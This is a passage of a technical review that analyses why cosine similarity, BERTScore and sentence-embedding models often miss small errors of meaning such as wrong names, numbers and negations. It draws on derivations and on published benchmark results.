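The part of d that is parallel to m makes m longer or shorter without turning it, so it hardly affects the cosine. Only the part at right angles to m, written d⊥, turns the vector. It moves the tip of m sideways by |d⊥|/n. When n is large, the angle in radians is about that sideways distance divided by the length of m:

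θ ≈ |d⊥| / (n × |m|)

For small angles, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, which gives

cos(m, m′) ≈ 1 − |d⊥|² / (2 × n² × |m|²)

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, each with a vector of length 1. If the average cosine between different tokens is c, their mean vector m satisfies |m|² = 1/50 + (49/50) × c. Replacing the right word with a wrong one whose cosine with it is w changes that token's vector by d, where |d|² = 2 − 2w. The table treats the whole change as perpendicular to m, which slightly overstates its effect.

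| Average cosine between the passage's tokens | Cosine of the wrong word with the right one | Fall in the passage's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, a plausible error leaves the passage with a cosine of 0.9999. In a 50-token text, the same gap of 0.15 would lower BERTScore's precision by 0.003, about 25 times the drop in cosine.

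The first row can be checked exactly. If all the token vectors are at right angles to one another, the old and new averages share 49 of their 50 parts, so their cosine is 49/50. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves more generally that replacing one of k such vectors lowers the cosine by about 1/k. The cosine falls far less when the token vectors point in similar directions, because averaging preserves what they share and partly cancels their differences. Anisotropy therefore narrows the range of scores even more for whole passages than for single tokens.

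The effect of a faithful rewording shrinks by the same factor as the effect of an error, so a small drop in similarity doesn't determine whether a wrong text outranks a correct one. If four faithful substitutions each have a cosine of 0.95 with the original word, each contributes a |d|² of 0.1. When their changes point in unrelated directions, they add up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 from one wrong word at 0.85. A correct text with those four rewordings therefore scores lower than a text with only that error, as happened with BERTScore.

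The formula's largest omission is that it treats the other 49 token vectors as fixed, when in a contextual model they change too. If each of them shifted by 0.05 in the same direction as d⊥, the total change would be about 3 instead of 0.55, and the passage's cosine would fall by 0.0035, thirty times as much as the formula predicts. If they shifted in unrelated directions, the fall would be only about 40% larger than predicted. A well-trained model could therefore respond to a one-word change far more strongly than the formula predicts, but mean pooling doesn't ensure that it will.

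The formula also doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which change n and therefore the weight of every token. It doesn't apply to models that use one special token's vector for the whole text, because they don't average the token vectors. In models that do average them, any later layers could magnify a difference. The derivation therefore proves a result about averages of vectors, but gives only an estimate for real embedding models.

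Swapped words are an extreme case. With fixed word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so their cosine similarity is 1. The averages can differ only if each word's vector depends on its context.

### What training for search rewards

Developers often train passage-embedding models to find documents. They use matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the model so that the matching passage scores higher than others. This is contrastive training. A common form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

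loss = −log( exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, pⱼ)/τ) )

q is the question, p is the right passage, and the sum runs over p and all the competing passages. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to small differences in cosine similarity.

The choice of rivals largely determines what the model learns. They usually include the passages that belong to the other questions in the same training batch. For a question about the Oslo headache trial, the rivals might be passages about volcanoes, football and tax law. A model that recognises medical trials can pick the right passage without using the year, because no rival describes the same trial with a different year. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as pulling together texts that share topics or important content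 words.

Lo calculated how little the loss rewards finer distinctions, using captions such as "a red car and a blue dog". The question was how much a model gains by learning which colour belongs to which object. For a simple version of the loss with one rival at a time, Lo proved that the gain over ignoring the pairing is at most

(π + π′) × log 2

plus a term that is negligible when the model separates different topics well. Here π is the share of rivals that deliberately swap the colours, and π′ is the share that happen to use the same words by accident. If one rival in 10,000 were a swap and accidental matches were rarer still, the possible gain would be about 0.00007. The bound holds for any way of scoring, however large the model.

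The proof is about swapped attributes. It is reasonable to infer that training gives equally little reward for a correct date if few rivals differ only in the date. The loss doesn't prevent a model from learning such details, and Lo notes that a model with unlimited capacity would do best by learning the pairings. Developers can also raise π by adding edited sentences to the training data, although Ralev and colleagues found that this made general search worse.

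Measurements fit the theory. Lo measured the distance between captions with swapped colours, using the text encoders of 18 image-text models, and found average distances of 0.195 to 0.321. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is 1 minus half the squared distance, so these distances correspond to cosines of roughly 0.98 to 0.95.

### Is one cosine space enough?

If training were the whole problem, better training could solve it. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the trouble is deeper. CLIP is a widely used model with one encoder for images and one for text, and it places both in the same space so that a picture and its caption have a high cosine. Kang and colleagues set out what an ideal space of this kind would have to do:

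- **Categorisation:** A picture of a car and a dog must be closer to "car" and "dog" than to "horse". Pictures of the same object must stay closer to each other than to pictures of other objects, even when colour or position differs.
- **Attribute binding:** A red car with a blue dog must not get the same vector as a blue car with a red dog.
- **Spatial relations:** Pictures with the same objects in different places or arrangements must differ, and those with the same arrangement must be closer together.
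- **Negation:** "Not a chair" must be further from "chair" than from anything else. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" must be closer than "chair" and "penguin", because many pictures fit both negations.

They conclude that a space that handles categorisation can't handle any of the other three. Their assumptions favour the model. There are no more objects than vector dimensions, the objects don't overlap in meaning, each has one typical picture and one word, and the encoders can place every vector optimally. The model is restricted to one vector of length 1 per image or text, and vectors are compared only by cosine.

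The argument begins with a picture of two objects. To be close to both objects and far from all others, Kang and colleagues reason, its vector should make the first two cosines as high as possible and the rest as low as possible. If the vectors of all objects sum to about zero, the best position is in the direction of

car + dog

where each word stands for its object's vector. Next, a red car must still be close to other cars, so its vector should be the car vector with a small step towards "red":

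red car = (1 − δ) × car + p × red

Here δ is small, and p is the size of the step. A blue dog gets a small step of size q towards "blue". If each colour is equally close to both objects, the steps are the same size whichever object has the colour. Adding the red car and the blue dog then gives a vector in the direction of

(1 − δ) × (car + dog) + p × red + q × blue

A blue car and a red dog add up to exactly the same thing, so the pairing is lost.

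The proof's first step is its weak point, because it requires the car and the dog to score as high as possible, while categorisation only requires them to score higher than the horse. Many positions meet this weaker requirement. For example, if we start from the sum and move the vectors of the two pairings slightly apart, the car and the dog still score higher than the horse, but the pairings no longer coincide.

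Lo proved a theorem based on this kind of objection. An embedding space with N-entry vectors can score every present object above every absent one, and the right caption above the swapped one, for scenes of up to N/2 objects, which is 256 for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. Lo's conditions don't require pictures of the same object to stay close together, and they don't cover spatial relations or negation.

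The proofs for spatial relations and negation also require the best possible position, while the conditions require only a better one. For negation, Kang and colleagues therefore make the vector for "not a chair" the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". The negations of two objects are then no closer than the objects themselves, which violates the condition that they be closer.

A less extreme position for "not a chair" avoids the conflict. Eleven objects can be spaced evenly, as in Kang and colleagues' proof, so that any two have a cosine of −0.1. If "not" has its own direction at right angles to all of them, "not a chair" can go halfway between that direction and the opposite of "chair". Its cosine is then −0.71 with "chair", 0.07 with "penguin" and 0.45 with "not a penguin". This placement meets all the listed requirements for negation. Kang and colleagues therefore show what goes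 wrong when a model places combinations at the sum of their parts, but not that a model must do so.

### From pictures to text

Ralev and colleagues apply the argument to text search. They state that any encoder must confuse some small changes of meaning with paraphrases if it groups texts by content, gives each text one vector, and is scored by cosine similarity. They call this theorem informal and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proofs, so the theorem has the same gap.

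Researchers can measure how closely real models' vectors match the sum of their parts. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, and that subtracting one object and adding another gives the vector of the edited scene. Such a sum loses track of which colour belongs to which object only if each object's vector is itself an exact sum of object and colour. For sentence embeddings, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found that adding up concepts often works, but that it sometimes fails in every model compared. The argument therefore applies to real text vectors only approximately.

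Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, also give direct evidence that text vectors keep information that, by this argument, they should lose. They tested CLIP on scenes with two objects. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption for a picture and one with the attributes swapped, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. But linear probes trained on the text vectors alone identified the attribute of a given object at least 99% of the time, even for combinations of object and attribute that weren't in their training data. Guessing would give 12% or 25%. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that both the image and text vectors contain the information, but CLIP doesn't use it when matching pictures to text.

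Negation can also leave a vector nearly unchanged. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts in an image-text model. The differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, so adding "not" does have a fairly consistent effect. But the difference was only 31% as long as a typical embedding, which for two vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95.

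A probe succeeds because it is trained to use the direction that encodes the relevant detail. Cosine similarity combines all directions without that training, so a meaning that occupies a small part of the vector has little effect on the score. This explanation applies to both text and images and does not depend on an impossibility theorem.

Tolerating paraphrase is in tension with noticing a swap. "A blue dog and a red car" means the same as "a red car and a blue dog", while "a blue car and a red dog" doesn't, yet all three contain the same words. Lo proved that the closer a model places both pairings to a neutral list of their words, the smaller the maximum possible distance between them. In the 18 text encoders, the average distance between swapped captions was only about 25% to 35% of that maximum, so today's models have room to separate them further, at least for colour swaps.

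### What a cosine can mean

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic doubt about cosine similarity in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study simple recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Some ways of training these models leave the scale of each vector entry undetermined, so models that make the same predictions can give very different cosine similarities.

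Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products predict interests of 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the first entry of both items and dividing the user's first entry by three changes the user to (2/3, 1) and the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the items' cosine is now 0.8. Doing the same to the second entries of the original vectors instead would make it −0.8.

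The training data gives no reason to prefer one of these versions over another. Steck and colleagues prove that in one such model, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0. A different form of training fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of meaning.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the entries can no longer be rescaled freely. Contrastive models usually keep vectors at this length during training, and Bouhsine's examples include CLIP and the sentence-transformers software.

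The criticism therefore applies more to BERTScore than to most sentence embeddings. BERT and RoBERTa are trained to predict missing words, and that training never uses the cosines between their middle-layer vectors. BERTScore scales those vectors to length 1 only after training, which Bouhsine warns can't undo distortions from training. Its cosines agree fairly well with human ratings, so they can't be wholly arbitrary, but that agreement was found by testing layers and doesn't follow from how the models were trained. For contrastive sentence embeddings, training adjusts the cosine itself, and what the cosine measures depends on the training pairs. In models built for search, it mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing.

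## Which errors BERTScore misses in controlled tests

In controlled tests, researchers insert known errors into correct sentences and measure how the score changes. BERTScore almost always gives a sentence with one error a lower score than the same sentence without it, but often a higher score than a correct sentence in different words. Wrong names, numbers and pronouns are among the errors that similarity metrics miss most often.

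Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2022. They are still relevant because several of them used roberta-large, BERTScore's default model for English.

### Names and dates

Zhang and colleagues reported the weakness themselves in 2019. Their ranking of 560 translations, in which rank 1 is the closest match, includes these five disagreements, among them the wrong date for Hungary's border closure:

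| Reference | Translation | Human raters | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the German language" | "English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night" | "in the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| "They got nothing" | "You got nothing" | 428 | 174 | 318 |
| "about 5ft 11in tall" | "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| "multiple variables at play" | "several variables play a role" | 30 | 446 | 552 |

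The sentence about German says that people who don't know the language have trouble finding work. Human raters ranked its translation third from last, presumably because it says "English" instead of "German". The translation also replaces "big obstacle" with "major hurdle" and "jobs market" with "labour market". BERTScore gives credit for such synonyms by design, but it apparently gives "English" similar credit because it is close to "German".

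The sentence about a man's height shows the opposite failure. Five feet eleven inches is 1.80 metres, so the translation is clumsy but correct. Recognising that the heights are equal requires a calculation, but BERTScore only compares tokens, and few of them match here. It ranked the translation with the correct height 420 places below the one with the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors", and add that BLEU has the same limitations.

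*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) measured how often metrics fail to score a correct paraphrase of a reference sentence above a near-copy of the reference that contains an error. The near-copies contained nine kinds of error in meaning, including a different person's name, a different number and the wrong pronoun. Another kind added a noun, so that "I love dogs" became "I love dogs and cats".

BERTScore scored the paraphrase above the faulty copy 60.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. BLEU did so only 27.2% of the time. Most of the established metrics did especially badly on names, numbers and pronouns, with accuracies of about 29% to 70%. They did better on added words, omitted words and scrambled word order. The result for added words may not carry over to an invented detail in a long summary, because an extra "and cats" makes up a large share of a short sentence.

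### Small translation errors

In 2021, Hanna and Bojar showed how much BERTScore's accuracy depends on which alternative the faulty text is ranked against. They used PE2rr, a collection of German sentences, each with a machine translation, a corrected copy of it, and an independent reference translation. In a sentence about women in Burkina Faso, for example, the machine translation left out the "who" in "who are branded as witches". The corrected copy restored it and kept most of the other words, while the independent translation had "declared as witches" and a different word order.

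In the easy setting, the independent translation is the reference, and BERTScore has to rank the corrected copy above the faulty machine translation. Both are worded differently from the reference, so the error is the main difference between the two translations being scored. In the hard setting, the corrected copy is the reference, and BERTScore has to rank the independent translation above the faulty one, even though the faulty one is almost identical to the reference and the independent one is worded differently.

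| Error in the machine translation | Sentences | Accuracy, easy setting | Accuracy, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 135 | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong word | 171 | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 164 | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong inflection | 72 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Wrong derived form | 16 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Contraction | 14 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 55 | 100% | 72.7% |

F1 is symmetric, so comparing the two correct versions gives the same score in both settings. The drop in accuracy therefore comes entirely from the faulty translation, which scores much higher against its own corrected copy than against an independent translation. A summary that copies its source but gets one detail wrong similarly scores high against that source.

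Untranslated words are the exception, probably because a German word has no close match in an English sentence. Accuracy in the hard setting also rises with the number of errors, as expected from the arithmetic. BLEU did far worse than BERTScore. Its accuracy was below 50% in the easy setting and below 13% in the hard one.

A fixed threshold would be risky because pairs of correct translations can score low, averaging 0.587 in PE2rr and 0.815 in a second collection, TQ-AutoTest. In the essays by non-native speakers, sentences with five errors left in still averaged 0.812, because they and their references were edits of the same original sentence. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the average correct pair in PE2rr and accept the average essay sentence with five errors.

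TQ-AutoTest consists of German sentences that each test one point of grammar or vocabulary. Hanna and Bojar counted a metric as right only if it scored a good translation above every bad one. Most sentences had two bad translations, so guessing would be right about 38% of the time. BERTScore was right 75.5% of the time, and BLEU 36.2%.

BERTScore was always right on ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, but it was right only 42.9% of the time on function words and 40.0% on punctuation. For the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?", the good alternative was "You're crazy, right?" and a bad one was "You're crazy, or?" These percentages are rough because the dataset is small and Hanna and Bojar kept categories with as few as five sentences.

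They conclude that BERTScore can detect differences in important content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors. This seems to conflict with the examples from Zhang and colleagues, since "English" and "Tuesday" are content words too. The explanation is probably that BERTScore's sensitivity depends on how far the wrong word is from the right one. Translating an ambiguous word in the wrong sense usually produces a word from an unrelated subject, whereas "Tuesday" is very close to "Monday".

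### One error against none

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made 35 kinds of changes, one at a time, to 1,000 English translations from ten languages. The changes included replacing a name, changing a number and deleting a verb. BERTScore scored the original translation higher than the damaged copy 98.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for BLEU. BERTScore did equally well on the errors that the paper classes as critical.

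Chen and Eger explain why their figure is so much lower than the one in *DEMETR*. In *DEMETR*, the original and the damaged copy have the same wording except for the error, so any drop in the score counts as a success. In *MENLI*, the correct sentence loses points for its different wording, so the metric succeeds only if the error lowers the score by more than that. The *MENLI* comparison is closer to real use, because someone checking a summary doesn't have a corrected copy to compare it with.

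The size of the drop is therefore more informative than its direction. Karpinska and colleagues divided the drop caused by each error by the drop caused by replacing the whole translation with a single full stop, their stand-in for an empty text:

| Change to the translation | Severity in *DEMETR* | Share of the drop for an empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Critical | 0.044 |
| Wrong gender of a pronoun | Critical | 0.067 |
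| Wrong verb aspect | Major | 0.099 |
| Spaces inserted around punctuation | Minor | 0.26 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | Minor | 0.33 |

One example of a wrong number changed the founding year of a Chinese consulate from 1979 to 1997. Lowercasing the sentence lowered the score more than seven times as much as this kind of error. Lowercasing can change several tokens, including names, while a wrong year may change only one. Formatting differences between a summary and its source could therefore easily hide a false number.

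### Numbers

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied numbers in much more detail in *FinNuE*. They collected 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and the annual reports of 55 large companies, and changed one number at a time. Some changes were random, usually up to 100% of the original value, and produced nine new versions of each sentence. Others followed one of seven rules, such as adding a decimal (3.5 to 3.56) or changing the scale (1,000 to 10,000). A language model then filtered out implausible versions, leaving 14,651 sets with random changes and 23,730 with rule-based changes.

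Their opening example has three sentences: "Revenue increased by 3.56%", the same sentence with 4%, and the same sentence with 40%. BERTScore gives the 3.56% and 4% sentences, which differ only by rounding, a score of 0.9639. It gives the 4% and 40% sentences a higher score of 0.9764, even though the figures differ by a factor of ten.

Huang and colleagues then ran three tests. In the triplet test, BERTScore has to score the version with the closest number above the one with the farthest number. In the listwise test, it has to rank all versions of a sentence by how close their numbers are to the original. In the cross-pair test, it compares changes in two different sentences and has to give the higher score to the sentence whose number changed less. The results for a standard BERT model were:

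| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet (accuracy) | 92.1% | 83.1% | 50% |
| Listwise (Kendall's τ) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Cross-pair (accuracy) | 67.3% | 48.2% | 50% |

FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on financial documents, did about equally well. Huang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore "largely ignores numerical magnitude".

Their own results don't fully support this. A metric that ignored the size of numbers would get about half of the triplets right, but BERTScore got 92% and 83%. The listwise results also show some sensitivity to size. Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.54 means that about 77% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.34 means about 67%. Part of this success may come from shared digits, though, because a number close to 12,500 is likely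 to also begin with "12" and may share that token.

In the opening example, the lower score of the sentence with 3.56% may reflect the number's format more than its size. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens but keeps "4" and "40" whole, so that sentence has two extra tokens with no real counterpart in the others. The model receives "4" and "40" as single tokens, without the digits inside them, which counts against Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the two match because they share a digit. Comparing 4% with 5% and with 40% would have been a better test of size.

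The cross-pair test is the hardest to interpret, because it measures every change by the absolute difference between two numbers. Changing $2 to $3 counts as smaller than changing $1,000 to $1,005, although the first is a 50% increase and the second only 0.5%. A metric that tracked proportional changes perfectly would be scored as wrong on this comparison.

Another problem is that Huang and colleagues ignore units when they define a number's value, so "15%" and "15M" both have the value 15. If the test applies this definition literally, rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion would count as a change of 109.89, although the amount is the same. Changing "1 week" to "7 days" would count as a change of 6, and changing it to "1 month" would count as no change. The paper gives both rewrites of "1 week" as examples of rule-based changes, so the accuracy of 48.2% may partly come from errors in the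 answer key.

Sentence length also affects the comparison, because one wrong token counts for more in a shorter sentence. A metric could score each number accurately and still rank the two sentences in the wrong order. The cross-pair result is therefore weak evidence about BERTScore's sensitivity to numbers.

For checking support, whether a metric scores a wrong number below a correct rewording matters more than whether it tracks the size of the error. If the source says 4%, then 5% and 40% are both unsupported, but a metric that tracked size perfectly would give 5% the higher score, making it more likely to be accepted as supported. *FinNuE* doesn't test wrong numbers against correct rewordings.

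Chen and Eger's *MENLI* tests number errors by comparing a correct paraphrase and a faulty copy with the same reference. In one example, the reference has trade growing to "more than $100 billion a year". The correct paraphrase writes the amount as "one hundred billion dollars", and the faulty copy changes it to "$814 billion". The faulty copy keeps the reference's number format, while the correct paraphrase looks quite different. The low accuracies on number errors in *MENLI* come from comparisons like this one.

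Changed numbers are also hard for at least one newer kind of checker to catch. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a test of MARC, a system that checks a meeting assistant's answers against the transcript. GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 correct answers. MARC caught 97.9% of the statements attributed to the wrong speaker and 94.8% of the reversed claims, but only 78.6% of the changed numbers. Of its 20 misses, 12 were changed numbers, typically with a single digit altered.

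### Negation and replaced sentences

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics on more heavily damaged text. They scored human-written summaries and translations against other people's versions, then damaged them in up to 18 ways. A metric passed a test if its average score over the whole dataset kept falling as the damage increased.

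BERTScore passed most of the tests, including the one for negation, in which "She went" becomes "She did not go". It also passed when He and colleagues switched names within a summary or replaced whole sentences with irrelevant ones. The summaries typically had only three sentences, so replacing even one changed about a third of the text, which makes the fall in the score unsurprising.

The negation test is also easier than it may seem, because turning "went" into "did not go" replaces one word with three, whereas dropping a "not" or writing "won't" for "will" changes a single word. In one of Chen and Eger's examples, the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak". The correct paraphrase changes only "economies" to "markets", and the faulty copy changes only "will" to "won't". BERTScore therefore scores the paraphrase higher only if "won't" is further from "will" than "markets" is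 from "economies".

One translation in the table by Zhang and colleagues is a doubtful example of a missed negation. In the reference, most Republicans "don't see Trump's temperament as a problem", and in the translation, they "see Trump's temperament is not a problem". BERTScore ranked the translation 34th, and human raters ranked it 290th. The two sentences mean almost the same thing, so the raters may have marked the translation down for its grammar.

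### Truncation

In tests by He and colleagues, BERTScore failed most clearly when they cut off the ends of summaries. They used 100 news articles, each with one published summary to damage and ten other human-written summaries as references. As they cut more tokens, recall fell but precision rose, and F1 did not fall as it should have.

For example, suppose a complete summary has a precision and recall of 0.900, so its F1 is also 0.900. If cutting the last sentence raises precision to 0.930 and lowers recall to 0.875, then

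F1 = 2 × 0.930 × 0.875 / (0.930 + 0.875) = 0.902

The shortened summary scores slightly higher than the complete one. Precision rises whenever the deleted tokens matched worse than the rest. He et al. suspect the score rose because different summaries of an article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end.

BERTScore passed the truncation test on single-sentence translations. The candidate and the reference usually differed by only a few words, so almost everything that He and colleagues cut had a close match in the reference. Cutting such words has little effect on precision but clearly lowers recall.

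He and colleagues advise users to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight. That is sensible for judging whether a summary is complete, but it doesn't help detect unsupported details, since a shortened summary is usually still supported by its source.

Relying on recall can reward copying the source. When He and colleagues submitted the whole article as its own summary, rescaled recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which is below the average for randomly paired sentences.

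### When the average falls but single errors pass

A metric can pass these tests and still miss many individual errors, because He and colleagues looked only at averages. Suppose changing a number in each of 100 translations lowers the score by 0.010 in 70 of them and raises it by 0.003 in the other 30. The average falls by 0.0061, so the metric passes, although 30 of the wrong translations score higher than their correct versions.

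He and colleagues used an automatic search to find real cases of this kind. Their program took a correct translation, tried deleting or replacing each token, and kept the change that left BERTScore highest. It repeated this until it had changed enough of the text. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised one sentence's score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" raised another's by 0.17%. Such changes were especially common for articles, pronouns and numbers, including dates and times.

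The program searched for changes that BERTScore would miss, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. He and colleagues also turned the patterns into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them throughout the dataset. BERTScore missed the changes in only some of the sentences.

A detector could still perform badly even if every error lowered the score. Suppose the scores of faithful texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error always lowers a text's score by 0.01. The metric would then be 100% accurate on a test like *DEMETR*, which compares each text with its own damaged copy. It would also pass a test like the one by He and colleagues, because the average score would fall.

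A detector, however, has to separate faulty texts from other, unrelated faithful texts. The difference between the scores of a random faithful text and a random faulty one has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The chance that the faithful text scores higher is therefore

AUROC = Φ(0.01 / 0.071) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. That is only slightly better than guessing. The error is easy to see when everything else stays the same, but ordinary differences in wording and style hide it when texts vary.

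*BUMP* (2022) contains 889 pairs of news summaries, each pairing a reference summary with a version that a person edited to introduce a single error. The metrics that best separated faithful from unfaithful summaries overall weren't always the ones that most consistently scored an edited summary below its original, so a good result on one test doesn't show that a metric will do well on the other.

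Researchers now also test whether scores fall as the number of errors rises. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues generated four increasingly wrong versions of correct answers. In an answer about American independence, the mildest version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the most extreme also replaces British rule with Spanish rule. They used these answers to test newer checkers built on large language models. But the wrong versions keep most of the correct answer's wording, so the test doesn't compare a wrong answer that reuses this wording with a correct answer that is worded differently, which is the comparison on which BERTScore does worst.

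## How embedding models compare on small changes of meaning

Sentence-embedding models, which represent a whole sentence or passage as one vector, differ widely in how far a small change of meaning moves that vector. The pairs of texts used in training explain these differences better than a model's size, age or rank on general benchmarks. Even the best models often miss negations and wrong numbers.

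### What the training pairs teach

In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), Chiang, Chuang and colleagues tested 60 models on pairs of sentences that differ by about one word. They edited each of 1,000 Reddit comments in six ways. Four edits replaced a word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or a random word that BERT had suggested for the gap, and two negated the sentence in different places. In one comment, "illegal" became "illegitimate", "legal" or "not illegal". Because some models give every pair a high cosine similarity, they adjusted each model's scores for its average on 250,000 random pairs.

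Models trained only on questions and their answers gave negated sentences high similarity scores. This makes sense because "the office is open on Monday" and "the office is not open on Monday" both answer a question about opening hours. Most models trained on paraphrases gave much lower scores when a sentence was negated or a word was replaced with its antonym. Their training data included examples from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contrastive training uses a contradiction as a hard negative, a wrong match that closely resembles the right one, and the model learns to place its embedding farther from that of the original sentence.

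A third group of models learned from 1.17 billion pairs of all kinds, only 0.24% of them from NLI. Most of these models rated a negated sentence as more similar to the original than a sentence with a harmless synonym. That fits Lo's proof that a model gains little from learning a distinction that few of its training examples require. Every model trained without labelled pairs was also insensitive to negation, and further training on NLI data made such models sensitive to it.

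Models whose average scores on the standard similarity tests differed by less than 0.2 points could behave very differently on the edited sentences. Chiang and colleagues don't say which behaviour is right, since a search engine may reasonably treat a sentence and its negation as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) similarly notes that a model trained to match paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer.

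### Edits made on a graph of the sentence

A detector has to rank a near-copy that contains an error below an accurate paraphrase. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on this comparison, using precisely controlled edits.

Their program first converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a node for biting, linked to the snake as the biter and to the tiger as the bitten. A rule then changes the graph, for example by swapping the two animals, and a language model writes a new sentence from the result. The program keeps the new sentence only if an NLI model is more than 90% confident that it and the original contradict each other. Two people checked 200 of the results and agreed in 98% to 100% of cases that the meaning had changed.

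The test pairs each edited sentence with a true paraphrase of the same original. An embedding model fails if it places the edited sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase. The rates below cover all the models together.

| Edit | What happens in the graph | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | A word gives way to its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation | A node gets a "not" | 29.2% |
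| Role swap | Two nodes change places | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | An outer node disappears | 10.3% |
| Broader term | "Snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

The filter is a likelier explanation for the low rate for broader terms than the subtlety of the change, which Li and colleagues say makes the rate plausible. A subtle change should be harder to notice. Replacing "snake" with "animal" rarely produces a contradiction, so the cases that survive the filter are probably unusual ones in which the meaning changed a lot. The filter affects missing details in the same way. One surviving example drops the "not" from a sentence about a crash whose cause "is not known", which effectively makes it a negation error.

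The program also made unintended changes. In one antonym example, it changed the name of the British minister David Willetts to "David Blankts". A garbled name lowers the similarity to the original and makes the edited sentence easier to reject, so the models might miss clean edits more often than the table suggests.

The paraphrases mattered as much as the edits. Li and colleagues took 1,737 cases from PAWS, a collection in which paraphrases share most of their words, and 11,456 from a set of freer paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The average overlap, meaning shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in both sentences, was 0.90 in PAWS and 0.40 in the ChatGPT set. These are the shares of cases in which four of the models preferred the true paraphrase:

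| Model | PAWS | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| komninos | 91.4% | 32.6% |

LaBSE, a multilingual model, had the best result of all 29 models when the paraphrase kept the original's wording, but was close to chance when it didn't. With the ChatGPT paraphrases, komninos scored the edited sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase about two times in three. A model's similarity score can therefore drop reliably for an edit and still drop more for a change of wording, as BERTScore can.

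### Why sentence-t5-large came first

On the combined score for both sets, sentence-t5-large led with 0.870, followed by ember-v1 with 0.842, and komninos came last with 0.495. Li and colleagues note that sentence-t5-large is built on T5, a language model trained to turn one text into another. That can't fully explain its lead, because gtr-t5-large is also built on T5 and came only 18th.

The two models differ in their later training. According to Chiang and colleagues, the sentence-t5 models were trained mainly on NLI data, while the gtr models were trained on questions and answers. Sentence-t5-large had therefore been trained to separate sentences from their contradictions, which is what Li and colleagues' test requires. The filter may have given it a further advantage by selecting edits that an NLI model classified as contradictions.

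Li and colleagues ran a second test that partly removed this advantage. They kept only edits that the NLI model rated as probably neutral, meaning that the original neither supports nor contradicts them. Sentence-t5-large still came first, although its accuracy with the ChatGPT paraphrases fell from 82.0% to 72.6%. The order of the 29 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two tests. The drop in accuracy matters for checking summaries because an added detail such as "mostly women" in the Oslo example is also neutral with respect to its source.

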